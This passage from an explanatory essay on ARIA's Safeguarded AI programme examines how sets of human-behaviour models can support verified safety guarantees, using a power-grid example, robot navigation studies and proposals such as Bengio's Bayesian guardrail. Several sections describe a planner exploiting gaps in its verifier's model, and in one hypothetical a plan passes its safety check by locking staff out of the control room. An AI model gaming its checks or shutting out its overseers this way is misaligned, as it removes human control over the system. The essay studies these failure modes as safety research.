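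ARIA then moved its applications work towards cybersecurity too. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, existing projects on physical systems would finish, but a planned second phase of funding for such systems would not go ahead. Dalrymple became an adviser and Nora Ammann took over as programme director.

The second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, followed in May 2026. It keeps the framework for Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty and moves the £18m reserved for machine learning to the tools. The first thesis aimed for an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. Ammann considers a timely consensus less likely now and gives priority to making society more resilient, starting with secure software. The second thesis describes a progression from deterministic models to probabilistic ones and then to "imprecise probabilistic models", a frontier still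 to be reached.

These changes make an early test of credal models of people less likely. A verified firewall hardly needs a human model, because its specification can require it to handle every possible message correctly, regardless of who sent it or why, whereas verifying a controller that balances an electricity grid would eventually have required someone to write down what households might do. The changes are not evidence that credal models of people failed, because none of the reasons given for them involves difficulty in modelling people.

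Ammann still lists robots in human environments, grid planning, hospital triage and epidemiology as possible later applications. She suggests that in fields where the causes are uncertain, such as epidemiology and economics, verification may have to check whether models are consistent rather than correct. That could make the assumptions in a model of human behaviour much easier to examine, but a consistent model can still be wrong about how people behave, and a planner could exploit that error.

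The new thesis also includes a social science strand, whose researchers are to study how people with different interests can agree on acceptable risks and on specifications, and how institutions can stay accountable. In this work, people decide what the system may do. The thesis has no strand devoted to the separate problem of predicting what people will do when the system acts.

### What the funded researchers have produced

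The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects and names imprecise probability among the teams' areas of expertise. Most of the titles concern the mathematics of modelling languages, probabilistic programs or proof methods, and none mentions human behaviour. The intended result is a dissertation-length definition of languages for writing world models, specifications and certificates. Somebody could write a credal model of people in such a language, but they would still have to develop the model themselves.

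Two of the project leaders work directly on sets of distributions. Kosoy led a project called "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety". Sam Staton, a computer scientist at Oxford, leads one on categorical probability, an abstract theory of how uncertain processes combine. A later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists Kosoy's project and six others as closed and the remaining fifteen, including Staton's, as active. It gives no reasons, and "closed" may just mean that a grant ended as planned.

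Staton's work addresses a practical problem in building large models from small ones. In the earlier example, a coin toss decides which of two messages households receive, and exactly one of them works. If the modeller treats "which message works" as a single unknown, the chance that nobody responds is exactly 1/2. If the modeller uses a separate unknown for each message, both might fail, and the chance can be anything from 0 to 1. When convex sets are combined in the standard way, the answer depends on whether the modeller puts the unknown before or after the coin toss, although the order should not matter.

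Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, solve this by giving each unknown a name. Two steps share an unknown exactly when they use the same name, and the order then stops mattering. They prove that combining models in this way never gives wider bounds than the standard method, and that it gives narrower ones in cases like the two messages. Participants at a December 2023 workshop for ARIA's programme had asked whether names could help in this way, so the paper answers part of their question. But it dates from May 2024, so much of the work was probably done before ARIA's funding began.

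A developer who uses one name for the unknown "willingness to respond" of two districts assumes that it rises and falls together in both. If the districts can differ, the set of models is too narrow and an unsafe plan may pass. Mistakenly using separate names is safer, since it only makes the set wider than necessary. Liell-Cock and Staton give a precise way to state such assumptions. Their examples are short abstract programs that return a colour, so they don't show which assumptions hold for people.

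Kosoy's closest result is the paper with Appel that used the people around a household robot as an example. It proves theorems about learning and does not build such a robot.

ARIA reports that an applied project on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, built a library of mathematical models of the processes, and begun testing tools with industrial partners. Such interviews are a good basis for modelling what people do in practice. However, ARIA describes models of supply-chain processes and doesn't mention credal sets or a verified plan.

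Nobody appears to have demonstrated a verified system with a credal model of people, even a small one. A small demonstration was planned early, in a list of first research projects that Kolly and Segerie include, meant for the third quarter of 2023. The project was to build a toy infra-Bayesian version of the video game Super Mario and then apply the same framework to smart electricity grids. A commenter on their post complained that most of the technical effort had gone into mathematical foundations, and argued for minimal prototypes that would test the doubtful assumptions sooner.

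A prototype of this kind no longer looks difficult to compute. Storm, for instance, already accepts ranges in place of exact probabilities, and a grid model with a few unknown numbers about households would be small compared with other models Storm can handle. The prototype's developers would still have to justify the ranges, including those for requests that no household has ever received.

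## Whether the set contains how people will actually behave

The guarantee from a credal set depends on the set containing how people will behave under the chosen plan, but developers have to build the set before anyone has seen that behaviour. They can ask experts for limits, compute limits from records, or keep every hypothesis the records have not ruled out. Any of these methods can produce a set that fits how people behaved under past plans but does not include how they will behave under the chosen one.

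### Limits from experts

The simplest method is to ask people who know the subject for the lowest and highest plausible value of each unknown number. If they think that households respond to a request with a probability between 0.75 and 0.98, the set is

C = {p : 0.75 ≤ p ≤ 0.98}

A set based on expert judgement has no known probability of containing how people will actually behave. Experts can take account of things missing from the records, such as a new electricity tariff. But people tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and the ranges they say they are 90% sure of usually contain the right answer much less than 90% of the time.

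An operator can make the set more likely to contain people's actual behaviour by asking several experts for a range and using the lowest and highest values that any of them gives. If each of three experts gives a range that misses the true value 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. If they have all read the same studies and make the same mistakes, the figure stays close to 30%.

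An expert who gives a range is probably thinking of requests like those the operator has already sent. The planner may propose something different, such as hourly messages that name the neighbours who haven't responded. The operator could ask the experts again about each plan the planner picks. But if they reject it, the planner will offer its next choice, and each round gives it another chance to find a plan that the experts misjudge.

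### Limits from records

A confidence region replaces the experts' judgement with a calculation. Suppose that households responded to 285 of the last 300 requests, or 95%. The standard exact method finds the lower limit L and the upper limit U from

P(285 or more responses, if p = L) = 2.5%

P(285 or fewer responses, if p = U) = 2.5%

This gives a range from 0.919 to 0.972. Plan B, which needs a response probability of at least 0.918, just passes. Ranges computed this way contain the true probability at least 95% of the time if every request has the same probability of a response and one outcome does not affect the next.

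Under those conditions the method is a good defence against lucky records. In the earlier example with 200 districts, the true probability was 0.80 everywhere, but the luckiest district typically had 47 responses to 50 requests, which made plan B seem safe there. The range for that record starts at 0.83, so the method rejects plan B. It would accept the plan only with a record of 50 out of 50, and the chance that any of the 200 districts has one is about 0.3%.

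The method gives no such protection if the plan changes the probability. Suppose the 300 requests were spread over many winters, and the planner now wants to send ten in a month. If people tire of requests as in the earlier example, the probability will fall to 0.79 by the tenth request, far below the range. More records of widely spaced requests would make the problem worse, because they would narrow the range around 0.95 and so allow plans that a wider range would have ruled out.

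The operator could instead test the new kind of request in randomly chosen districts, keeping the reserve power plant running so that a poor response would use fuel but not cause a blackout. The trial would give valid limits for that kind of request until people's habits change. If the planner then proposed a different kind of request, the operator would need to run another trial.

Conformal prediction is a related method that works with any human model, including a neural network nobody can interpret. The operator measures how far the model's predictions were off on n past evenings that it was not fitted to, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. The range for the next evening is

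prediction ± the k-th smallest error, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

α is the acceptable chance of a miss. With 99 past evenings and α = 1%, k is 99, so the operator uses the largest error. If the model predicts that 80% of households will respond and its largest past error was 12 percentage points, the range is 68% to 92%. A plan that avoids a blackout everywhere in this range has at most a 1% risk of causing one. With fewer than 99 evenings, k is larger than n and the method gives no limit.

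The guarantee holds however bad the model is, as long as the evenings are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to occur in any order. But it applies only to the average over all evenings. If 1% of evenings are very cold, the range could be wrong on every one of them and the guarantee could still hold.

A new plan makes the next evening unlike the past ones. If the plan changes the probability of any event by at most ε, the chance of a miss is at most α + ε. With α = 1% and ε = 5%, the bound rises from 1% to 6%. As with the simulation lemma, nobody can measure ε for a plan that has never run.

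### Every hypothesis that the data have not ruled out

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action just before an AI system takes it. It starts from a list of hypotheses about the world, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as data come in. Hypotheses count as plausible until their probability falls below a cut-off set by a small number α. The guardrail then uses the most pessimistic of the plausible hypotheses:

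real probability of harm ≤ max over plausible hypotheses of P(harm | hypothesis, action)

The 2024 version of *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* proves that this holds at every moment, with an overall probability of at least 1 − δ, if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true hypothesis)

The proof depends on how the probability of the true hypothesis changes as data come in. One divided by that probability does not rise on average, like the money of a gambler in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 5% chance of reaching £20. In the same way, there is at most a 5% chance that the probability of the true hypothesis will ever fall below a twentieth of its starting value. If the cut-off is lower than that, the true hypothesis will probably never drop out of the set.

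Suppose the list contains only response probabilities of 0.95 and 0.80, with equal priors. For δ = 5%, α has to be below 0.025, so the guardrail can drop 0.80 once the data favour 0.95 by about 40 to 1. If households respond to 38 of the next 40 requests, the data reach that ratio and Plan B passes once 0.80 is dropped.

This method can allow for changes that a confidence region would miss. For example, the operator could add a third hypothesis, with a prior of 2%, that people respond with a probability of 0.95 while requests are rare but only 0.70 once they come weekly. Past requests were all rare, so this hypothesis fits the records exactly as well as a constant 0.95. It therefore stays plausible, and any plan that needs a good response to weekly requests fails under it. α has to be below 0.001 to protect such an unlikely hypothesis. If the true probability is a constant 0.95, the operator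 then typically needs about 75 requests instead of about 40 to rule out 0.80, which is a modest amount of extra data.

But the operator had to think of the third hypothesis. If it is not on the list, no amount of data about rare requests will add it. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* therefore makes its result conditional on a sufficiently broad prior. The result does not require examples to be independent or their distribution to stay the same, so people can change over time as long as some hypothesis in the set describes the change.

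The forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* describes the assumption that the truth is on the list, and the requirement that the list be countable, as the frontier for further research rather than as embarrassing flaws. That is fair for mathematics, but for a model of people, the first assumption takes for granted that the list includes how they will actually behave, which is the point in question. Choosing α is also difficult in practice, because its limit depends on the prior probability of a hypothesis that nobody can identify in advance. Experiments with the method so far cover only toy problems small enough for exact Bayesian calculation.

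### Robots that predict where people will walk

Robotics researchers have tested sets of human models with real people, because a robot that shares a room with someone needs to know where that person might be in the next few seconds. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, start from the noisily rational model and assume that people walk straight to a known goal. They reinterpret β, which normally describes the person's reliability, as a measure of how far the robot should trust its human model. After every movement, the robot updates its beliefs about ten or so possible values:

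new probability of β ∝ P(movement | β) × old probability of β

A robot can quickly lose trust in its model of a person. Suppose β has only two possible values. A sudden swerve has a probability of 0.01 under the high value and 0.125 under the low value, which treats eight directions as equally likely. If the robot starts with 90% belief in the high value, that belief falls to 42% after one swerve and 5% after two. The robot then expects that the person could go almost anywhere, so it keeps its distance. Trust can also recover, because older observations gradually lose weight.

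Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone, which rejected plans with a computed collision probability above 1%. They compared their method with one that always trusted the human model and another that hardly trusted it.

| What the person did | Distance kept by the drone that adjusted its trust | Its travel time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walked straight to a known goal | Similar to the other two | Similar |
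| Walked around a coffee spill that the drone did not know about | Greater than the other two | Shorter |
| Visited two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar to the other two | Several seconds shorter |

Of these cases, the unknown goal is the closest to behaviour that the developers left out, and there the method saved time but did not noticeably improve safety. The clear gain in safety was in the coffee spill case.

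Another limit of the tests is that they used recordings of people, who could not react to the drone. Fisac and colleagues explicitly assume that people do not react. They argue that this is realistic for small drones that stay out of the way, and that a person who avoids the drone only increases safety. But lowering β, which reduces trust in the model, would not prepare the drone for a person who tries to catch it, because even with β at zero the model predicts movement in random directions rather than a deliberate approach.

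Their safety certificate can also understate the risk. Computing the collision probability for a whole flight was too slow, so the planner used the highest probability at any single moment. A flight with ten moments at 0.9% each would pass the 1% limit, although the total risk would be about 8.6% if the moments were independent. Fisac and colleagues accept that the approximation is optimistic and rely on the drone to replan before a collision. That is reasonable at walking pace, but a grid operator who has already switched off the reserve plant may have no time to replan when households ignore a request.

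Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, move closer to a credal set. Their robot also has beliefs about where a person is going, but uses them only to divide movements into likely and unlikely ones. At each moment it allows for every movement in the set

{movement : P(movement | current beliefs) ≥ δ}

and treats all of these as equally possible. (Here δ is a threshold for single movements, not the chance of failure in the Bayesian bound.) The robot then computes everywhere the person could get to by such movements, including how its own beliefs would change along the way, and plans a path that avoids all those places.

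In the main example from Bansal and colleagues, a robot predicts that a person will walk to one of two goals, but the person heads for a third goal midway between them. An ordinary Bayesian predictor gave too little probability to the places straight ahead, and in simulation the robot collided with the person. The robot that used the set went around. The results differed because a series of moderately likely movements can be very unlikely as a whole. Five movements with a probability of 0.3 each have a joint probability of only 0.24%, so a robot that ignores unlikely positions may ignore the place those movements lead to. The set still includes that place because its threshold applies to each movement separately. Bansal and colleagues also demonstrated the method with a wheeled robot and a human participant, but they don't report the number of trials.

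The computed region contains every place the person can reach by movements that are at least δ-likely under their true behaviour, provided that each of those movements is also at least δ-likely under the robot's beliefs. The robot therefore only has to sort movements correctly into likely and unlikely, which is much easier than finding the right probabilities or even the right goal.

The same threshold, δ = 0.1, could be dangerous for a grid with a 1% limit on blackouts. The verifier would drop the original human model's 5% chance that households don't respond, and plan B's computed risk would fall from 0.69% to 0.2%, even though most of the real risk comes from the dropped behaviour. A threshold is safe only if the discarded behaviour is harmless or its total probability is well below the limit on harm. There is also no guarantee about the walking person's less likely movements, which fall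 outside the computed region.

The same method can calculate how long a robot should wait before trusting its human model. Bansal and colleagues considered a robot that begins 90% sure that a person is wandering at random, when the person is walking straight ahead with small deviations. Depending on the person's movements, the robot needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90% sure of the truth. The slowest case is someone who keeps veering by 15 degrees, which is only just likely enough to count as walking straight. A cautious robot would guard against both kinds of behaviour for the full 11.2 seconds. The calculation assumes that one of the two descriptions is correct, so it gives no waiting time for behaviour that fits neither.

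### Why a good prediction can rest on a wrong theory of people

Some models of human behaviour infer what people want from what they do, then use the inferred preferences to predict what they will do next. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied this inference in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). Inverse reinforcement learning uses behaviour to infer a reward function, which is a numerical description of preferences. To do this, it must assume something about how people choose, such as that they are noisily rational or always pick the best option. Skalse and Abate worked out how far real behaviour can depart from such an assumption before the error in the inferred preferences exceeds a given amount. They concluded that even very mild departures can cause very large errors.

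The noisily rational formula for two options shows one way this can happen. Turned around, it gives

β × difference in value = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of choosing the better option. If p is 99.9%, the right-hand side is 6.9, and if p is 99.99%, it is 9.2. A change of less than a tenth of a percentage point in behaviour raises the inferred strength of preference by a third.

This error hardly affects predictions of behaviour, since either value implies that nearly everybody will choose the same option. Two models can attribute completely different preferences to people and still make the same predictions about what they will do in familiar situations. Skalse and Abate's result therefore does not prove that models of humans predict badly, and a verifier that only has to determine whether households will respond does not need information about their preferences.

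The trouble starts when a plan changes the situation. Suppose that smart thermostats carry out the operator's requests unless somebody objects. On a typical evening, 80% of households don't notice the request, and their thermostats go along with it. Of the 20% who notice, three quarters opt out. The overall response is

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.85

Most households that choose prefer not to take part, but a model that assumes every household made a choice will imply that people like taking part. The model predicts the response perfectly as long as the requests stay discreet. If the planner then adds a loud alert to each request, expecting the response to stay at 85% or rise, everyone notices and the response falls to 25%.

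Tests on past data cannot distinguish the two explanations, because both give exactly 85%, so a credal set would have to contain both. If it contained only models in which everyone chooses, with a range of values for β and for the strength of people's preferences, it could look broad and still leave out how people will actually behave. The breadth of a set matters less than whether it includes the different possible explanations for the recorded behaviour.

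### Behaviour that nobody thought to include

A commenter under davidad's post described the hope that some model in the set would reveal any hidden harm. The same commenter listed an obvious difficulty, which is that whatever can find the plan also puts "adversarial pressure" on the theorem that the plan is safe.

In the earlier calculation, 9,000 of the 10,000 candidate plans were unsafe and cheaper than the safe ones. If the set fails to show the harm in 1 in 1,000 unsafe plans, independently of one another, the planner will almost certainly choose a plan whose harm the set doesn't show. If the developers widen the set so that it fails for only 1 in 100,000, the chance is still 8.6%. To bring it below 1%, the set must fail for no more than about 1 in 900,000. Sets of models therefore help a great deal, but even a set that covers nearly everything may not be enough against a planner that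 searches many plans.

Critics such as Andrew Dickson doubt that anyone can model systems this complex accurately enough for a proof to mean much. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that the model does not have to be exact. For example, a model can be correct if it predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, not exactly what it will be. They add that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so others can dispute them.

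The reply about exactness works for people in some cases. A household cannot draw more power than its main fuse allows, whatever its members think of the operator. A set based on such limits does not depend on psychology and remains valid under any plan. Planners can also reasonably predict the average of a large group more confidently than one person's choice. Some defenders concede that the approach suits problems that depend on individuals' actions only where the law of large numbers smooths those actions out.

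The law of large numbers is less useful for predicting a group's response when people influence one another. If a million households each respond with a probability of 0.80 and decide independently, the share that responds typically varies by only 0.04 percentage points. If households read the same news or talk to each other, so that any two households' decisions have a correlation of 0.01, the share typically varies by 4 percentage points. Adding more households would not reduce this variation. A plan that makes people talk about the grid operator could also raise the correlation above any level in the records.

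A model makes some assumptions more explicit than others. Anyone who reads that the response probability lies between 0.75 and 0.98 can object that 0.75 is too high. It is harder to notice that the model leaves out rumours, or thermostats that act on their own, because the text doesn't mention them. An audit is therefore a better check on the numbers in a human model than on its list of possible behaviours. This is no reason to prefer informal methods, since an ordinary test of an AI system could miss the same omission.

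Developers can leave room for behaviour that they have not thought of. Kolly and Segerie compare this with the analysis of market prices, where a standard pricing model needs to be supplemented by the possibility of a crash that nobody can give a probability. One way to do it is to suppose that the ordinary human model is right with a probability of at least 1 − ε, and that otherwise people may do anything at all. Statisticians call this a contamination model. The worst-case risk is then

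(1 − ε) × risk in the ordinary model + ε × 100%

if the worst behaviour would make a blackout certain. Plan B has a risk of 0.69% in the ordinary model, so it meets the 1% limit only if ε is at most about 0.3%. This covers unknown behaviour without anyone having to describe it, which seems the best available answer to the critics on this point. It does require a limit on how often such behaviour occurs, however, and a planner can make it more common by choosing plans unlike any that people have experienced.

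Another option is to restrict how the system can affect people. In *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, davidad gives the example of robots that install solar panels and talk to people only through a highly structured script. He suggests that very capable systems should influence people's minds only by achieving goals people agreed on beforehand. A system that cannot write its own messages cannot invent a new kind of appeal, so developers' models have to cover far fewer human reactions.

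In reply, Joe Collman doubted that this deserves the name "guaranteed safe". A system can manipulate people indirectly, for example by leaving information out, and Collman asked what assurance there is against mechanisms nobody has considered. In a separate exchange, Wei Dai questioned davidad's plan to use a high degree of Knightian uncertainty about human decisions to keep an AI from interfering with people. Almost anything useful the system does will affect what people do later. It must therefore be free to cause such effects but not to spread propaganda, and Dai could not see how the uncertainty would separate the two.

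These objections are harder to answer for a system that runs a country's economy than for one that sends a grid's requests. If the grid operator fixes the wording and allows at most one request a week, it can test exactly that policy and measure the response. The reactions still missing from the set would then be reactions to something other than a new message, such as a news story about the scheme or a winter colder than any in the trial.

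## When the set is so wide that no useful plan passes

Developers who fear that their set of human models leaves something out can add more models. But an extra model can raise a plan's worst-case risk and never lower it, so more plans fail as the set widens. In the grid example, if households may respond with any probability from 0 to 1, plan B has a worst-case risk of 10%, ten times the limit. Plan A still passes at 0.5%, because it relies on the reserve plant and not on households. But it also relies on the staff who run the grid. If the set allows them to cut the power whenever they like, the worst-case risk is 100% for plan A, plan B and a plan that does nothing.

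In davidad's view, if his design fails, the most likely result is that the AI system does nothing. This is much better than a disaster, but the developers will notice it immediately and be tempted to narrow the set until a plan passes. If they try twenty narrower sets and keep the one that lets plan B through, they have repeated the planner's search by hand, with the same bias towards favourable errors.

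A set that is too wide can also favour the wrong plans. Suppose a third plan locks the staff out of the control room. Nobody can then cut the power, so the worst-case risk falls back to 0.5%, and this is the only plan that passes. Joe Collman raised a general form of this worry in a reply to davidad, saying that most ways of keeping the risk of catastrophe below a strict threshold might be highly undesirable for reasons that the specification doesn't mention.

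A set can contain many models and still let useful plans pass. In a forum discussion of the framework by Dalrymple and colleagues, a critic asked how a system that is conservative over a million models would "ever do anything". A defender replied that models can disagree about nearly everything and still agree on what matters. For example, a million models of a town could each predict that different households will ignore a request. If at least 75% of households respond in every model, a plan that needs 70% to respond passes under all of them. But a single model in which harm is likely can block a plan, and someone can nearly always describe a human reaction that would make a plan harmful.

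### The freezing robot problem

Roboticists have dealt with this problem for years in robots that move through crowds. A simple cautious planner assumes only that each pedestrian has a top speed, and avoids everywhere they could reach. If the top speed is 2 metres per second, a pedestrian could be anywhere within 1 metre after half a second and within 10 metres after five seconds. That 10-metre circle covers 314 square metres, which is most of a square 20 metres by 20. With two or three people in the square, the planner may find no path across that is certain to stay clear, so the robot stops, even though people cross the square all day.

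*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, notes that this kind of planning needs no accurate prediction of behaviour as long as the limits on movement hold, and that it is a known cause of the freezing robot problem in dense crowds. Trautman and Krause, who described the problem in 2010, argued that better predictions of each pedestrian would not solve it. People get through a dense crowd because they make room for one another, and a planner that predicts each person separately will not find the gaps this creates.

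A model of that cooperation can get the robot moving again, but the plan is safe only if people do make room. In the driving experiments by Rhinehart and colleagues, the overconfident planner made the same kind of assumption and nearly collided whenever the other driver did not yield.

*MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) tested a planner that penalises paths through places where people will probably be. The robot had no collisions in 300 trials, whereas a version without these predictions did much worse as the crowd grew denser. However, the share of trials in which the cautious robot ran out of time rose from 7% to 59%. Collision-free paths still existed, unlike in the classical freezing problem, but the penalties covered so much of the space that few paths scored well. Designers can therefore reduce the delays by adjusting the penalties,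 but a verifier with a fixed limit on risk has no similar setting to adjust.

A planner can sometimes avoid the trade-off by finding a better plan. In *HiCrowd* (2026), the robot follows streams of pedestrians, even if this means a detour. It froze less often than the other planners in every test, including tests with recorded pedestrians who could not react to it, so the improvement did not depend on people making way. But it did require a stream of people going in a useful direction. It is hard to tell how far results like these extend to denser crowds because, according to *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026), many demonstrations report neither controlled crowd densities nor tests at densities beyond those used in development.

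### Counting only the harm that the system adds

One remedy is to ignore harm that would have happened anyway. Dalrymple gives an example of such a specification in ARIA's first thesis. In words, it is

P(someone comes to harm if the AI controller acts, and the same person would not have come to harm if it did nothing) < 10⁻⁴

To compute this, the verifier runs the world model twice with the same values for unknowns such as the weather, equipment faults and people's dispositions. The controller acts in the first run and does nothing in the second. A case counts against the controller only if someone is harmed in the first run but not in the second. The probability of such a case has to be below 1 in 10,000.

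Suppose "doing nothing" on the grid means the staff keep the reserve plant running, as under plan A. If they would cut the power whatever the system does, the blackout happens in both runs and doesn't count as added harm. Plan A adds no harm, so it passes, even though its ordinary risk of 0.5% is fifty times the limit. A system that does nothing also passes, because the two runs are identical.

The comparison is harder for plan B, which has a risk of 0.69% in the original human model. If every blackout under plan A would also happen under plan B, then plan B adds 0.19%. If the two plans would never lead to blackouts on the same evening, it adds the full 0.69%. Plan B does not pass in either case, but we cannot tell from records which figure is right, because each evening happens only once, with the plan or without it.

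*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) argues that a definition of harm must compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. It shows that any definition based only on what actually happened conflicts with basic intuitions in some cases. For example, a household loses power whether a storm or the controller causes the blackout, but most people would blame the controller only in the second case.

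Under the formula, harm that people would do anyway does not count against the controller, but harm that its plan provokes does. If the set includes an employee who cuts the power only when the system sends a request, the blackout happens only in the run where the controller acts, so it counts. A set in which people may react in any way to anything would therefore still block every plan they might notice, so developers still have to limit the reactions that the set includes.

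The baseline can also become too lenient. Once the staff have retired and nobody else can run the grid, doing nothing means a blackout every evening. By this definition, the controller could then cause blackouts without adding any harm. Developers could prevent this by continuing to compare the controller with the old staff, but it would get harder every year to say what the staff would have done.

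The formula is very strict for plans that do something. It does not count the people the system protects, so a plan that saves a hundred people from harm fails if it is likely to harm one person who would otherwise have been safe. The limit also applies to the chance that anyone comes to harm. If the system affects a million people and their risks are independent, each person's added risk has to be below about 1 in 10 billion. A limit this strict could easily leave a developer with a system that does nothing.

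### Minimising regret

Another remedy is to measure the worst case by regret. A plan's regret under a given human model is how much worse it performs than the best available plan under that model. The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, chooses the plan whose largest regret across the models is smallest.

Suppose that a blackout costs 1,000 units and running the reserve plant costs 30. The expected costs of the two plans are then:

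| | Households respond | Households ignore the request | Staff cut the power | Highest cost | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A | 35 | 35 | 1,030 | 1,030 | 33 |
| Plan B | 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 65 |

A rule that minimises the highest cost picks plan B. If the staff cut the power, there is a blackout under both plans, but plan B avoids the expense of the reserve plant. The choice therefore depends on sabotage, which neither plan can prevent, and not on the difference in blackout risk. The regret rule picks plan A because it compares only the costs that the choice of plan can change.

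But a plan with low regret can still carry a high risk of harm. If every available plan had a 30% risk of a blackout, they could all have almost zero regret. The rule can therefore help a planner choose among plans, but the planner still needs a limit on the probability of harm.

The result also depends on which plans the planner happens to put on the list. For example, a plan C might sell the reserve plant's fuel for 60 units and rely entirely on households. It would cost −58 if they respond, 440 if they don't, and 940 if the staff cut the power. Its largest regret is 405, so the rule would never choose it. But adding it to the list raises plan A's largest regret to 93, while plan B's stays at 65, so the rule now picks plan B.

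### Ruling out rare behaviour and sudden changes

Developers could also leave very unlikely behaviour, such as sabotage by the staff, out of the set. As with the robot that ignored unlikely movements, this is safe only if the total probability of the harmful behaviours they leave out is well below the limit on harm. If evenings are independent and equally risky, an operator needs about 300 evenings in a row without a behaviour, or a little over three winters, to be 95% confident that it happens on fewer than 1 evening in 100. For 1 evening in 10,000, the operator needs about 30,000 evenings, or more than 330 winters. Records alone can therefore justify leaving out a behaviour when the limit is 1%, but hardly when it is 10⁻⁴. In both cases, a new plan may make the behaviour more common.

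A limit on how fast behaviour can change still allows every behaviour in the set, but rules out sudden shifts to it. This is why the cautious robot can still move if it looks only half a second ahead. On the grid, suppose the response probability is 0.95 at the first request and can fall by at most 0.02 between requests. The worst case is then 0.93 for the second request and 0.91 for the third. Plan B needs at least 0.918, so the first two requests pass but the third does not, unless the operator measures the response again first.

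This kind of limit does not protect against a sudden change, such as a rumour that spreads overnight. Developers have to estimate from past behaviour how quickly people can change their minds, because there is no limit comparable to the physical one on a pedestrian's speed, which applies whatever the robot does.

### Choosing tasks that depend little on people

If a plan's safety hardly depends on what people do, widening the set of human models is unlikely to make it fail the check. Kolly and Segerie argue similarly that a system that passes the check will be very cautious and unlikely to attempt risky physics experiments, so its world model doesn't need advanced physics. A commenter on their post extends this to society, arguing that developers need a detailed model of chemistry and physics, to make sure the system doesn't physically hurt people, but can manage with a coarser model of economics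 and politics. That seems right for harms such as poisoning or removing the oxygen from a room, but it doesn't cover harm that results from people's decisions.

A very wide set of models makes the planner less useful. davidad thinks that some valuable and ambitious tasks, such as installing solar panels, can probably be specified without leaving the system unable to act. But he accepts that these tasks may not be enough to end the period of acute risk from AI, which was the purpose of his original plan.

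A commenter on the post by Kolly and Segerie doubted that even tasks of this kind are feasible, and found it quite implausible that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory with this approach. The commenter considered such a factory close to the minimum needed for the AI systems to be useful, and asked how the plan would handle robots that do household chores or software that people run on their own computers.

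A similar dispute arose over the framework by Dalrymple and colleagues. A critic argued that the variables in a safety specification can depend on almost anything, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting the world. A defender replied that this depends on the specification, and that a proof can often ignore most of the world. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the earth's climate. Cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without predicting what its users will do.

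Which side is right probably depends on the harm. A limit on the force of a factory's robot arms is like the bridge, because it protects workers even when they do something unexpected. But a proof about the arms doesn't show what customers will do with the robots the factory makes, which depends on human behaviour. So a certificate for the factory could be sound and still cover only part of what people worry about.

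In ARIA's first thesis, Dalrymple uses a simplified game-theoretic model to estimate how useful AI must remain if it is used only with quantitative guarantees. In this model, rival developers could agree to that restriction if it brought more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime and took less than 15 years. A forum commenter doubted that a scheme that gives up 95% of the value would attract people, and thought it would probably need worldwide enforcement. It is unclear whether tasks that hardly involve people could supply even 5%.

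### Why messages are the hardest case

A message acts only through its effect on people, so physical limits help little. Kolly and Segerie report davidad's example that you can be confident your hearing is safe below 80 decibels, even if you don't understand music. The same limit would protect your ears during a speech, but it wouldn't restrict what the speech persuades you to do.

Suppose the grid's set includes people who might do anything after reading any text. Somebody in the set will then respond to a request to turn down the heating by burning charcoal indoors to keep warm, which can be fatal, so the request fails the check. A warning not to burn charcoal also fails, because it will prompt somebody in the set to do so.

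The counterfactual formula does not help here. If a message causes someone harm, all of that harm counts, because it would not have happened had the system stayed silent. Regret works somewhat better because it includes the harm that silence allows. In a model where the warning would have saved lives, staying silent has high regret.

For rare behaviours, a limit on how much a message can change their frequency is far more useful as a ratio than in percentage points. Suppose that 1 household in a million burns charcoal indoors on a cold evening. In a city of a million households, a rule that no message changes the frequency of any behaviour by more than one percentage point would allow another 10,000 households to do so. A rule that no message can more than double the frequency would allow only one more. The second rule is much harder to justify, however, because an experiment would need millions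 of households to detect a change in something so rare.

In the comments on Kolly and Segerie's post, a commenter named Fabien asked whether a formal world model would have to include every zero-day (a security flaw that the defenders don't yet know about). Fabien called computers the easy case, and said that for speech it was unclear how anyone would even begin to prove that a statement does not persuade people in ways they would not have approved of beforehand.

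This adds a problem of specification to the problem of prediction. A doctor who persuades a patient to take a medicine and a fraudster who persuades the same patient to buy a fake one both change the patient's mind. Even a perfect prediction of what the patient will do doesn't show which kind of persuasion the patient would have approved of.

Someone replying to Fabien suggested making the world model cautious. During training, developers would reject and penalise any action that might exploit a flaw, unless the model could rule this out with high confidence. The system would then learn to prefer simpler actions that are easier to verify. The person conceded that how much such a system could still be asked to do is an open question. Fabien agreed that it is easier to show that one action is very unlikely to exploit a flaw than to show that no flaw exists, but guessed that nothing competitive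 would be available soon. If developers applied the same rule to speech, the system would probably learn to use short stock phrases.

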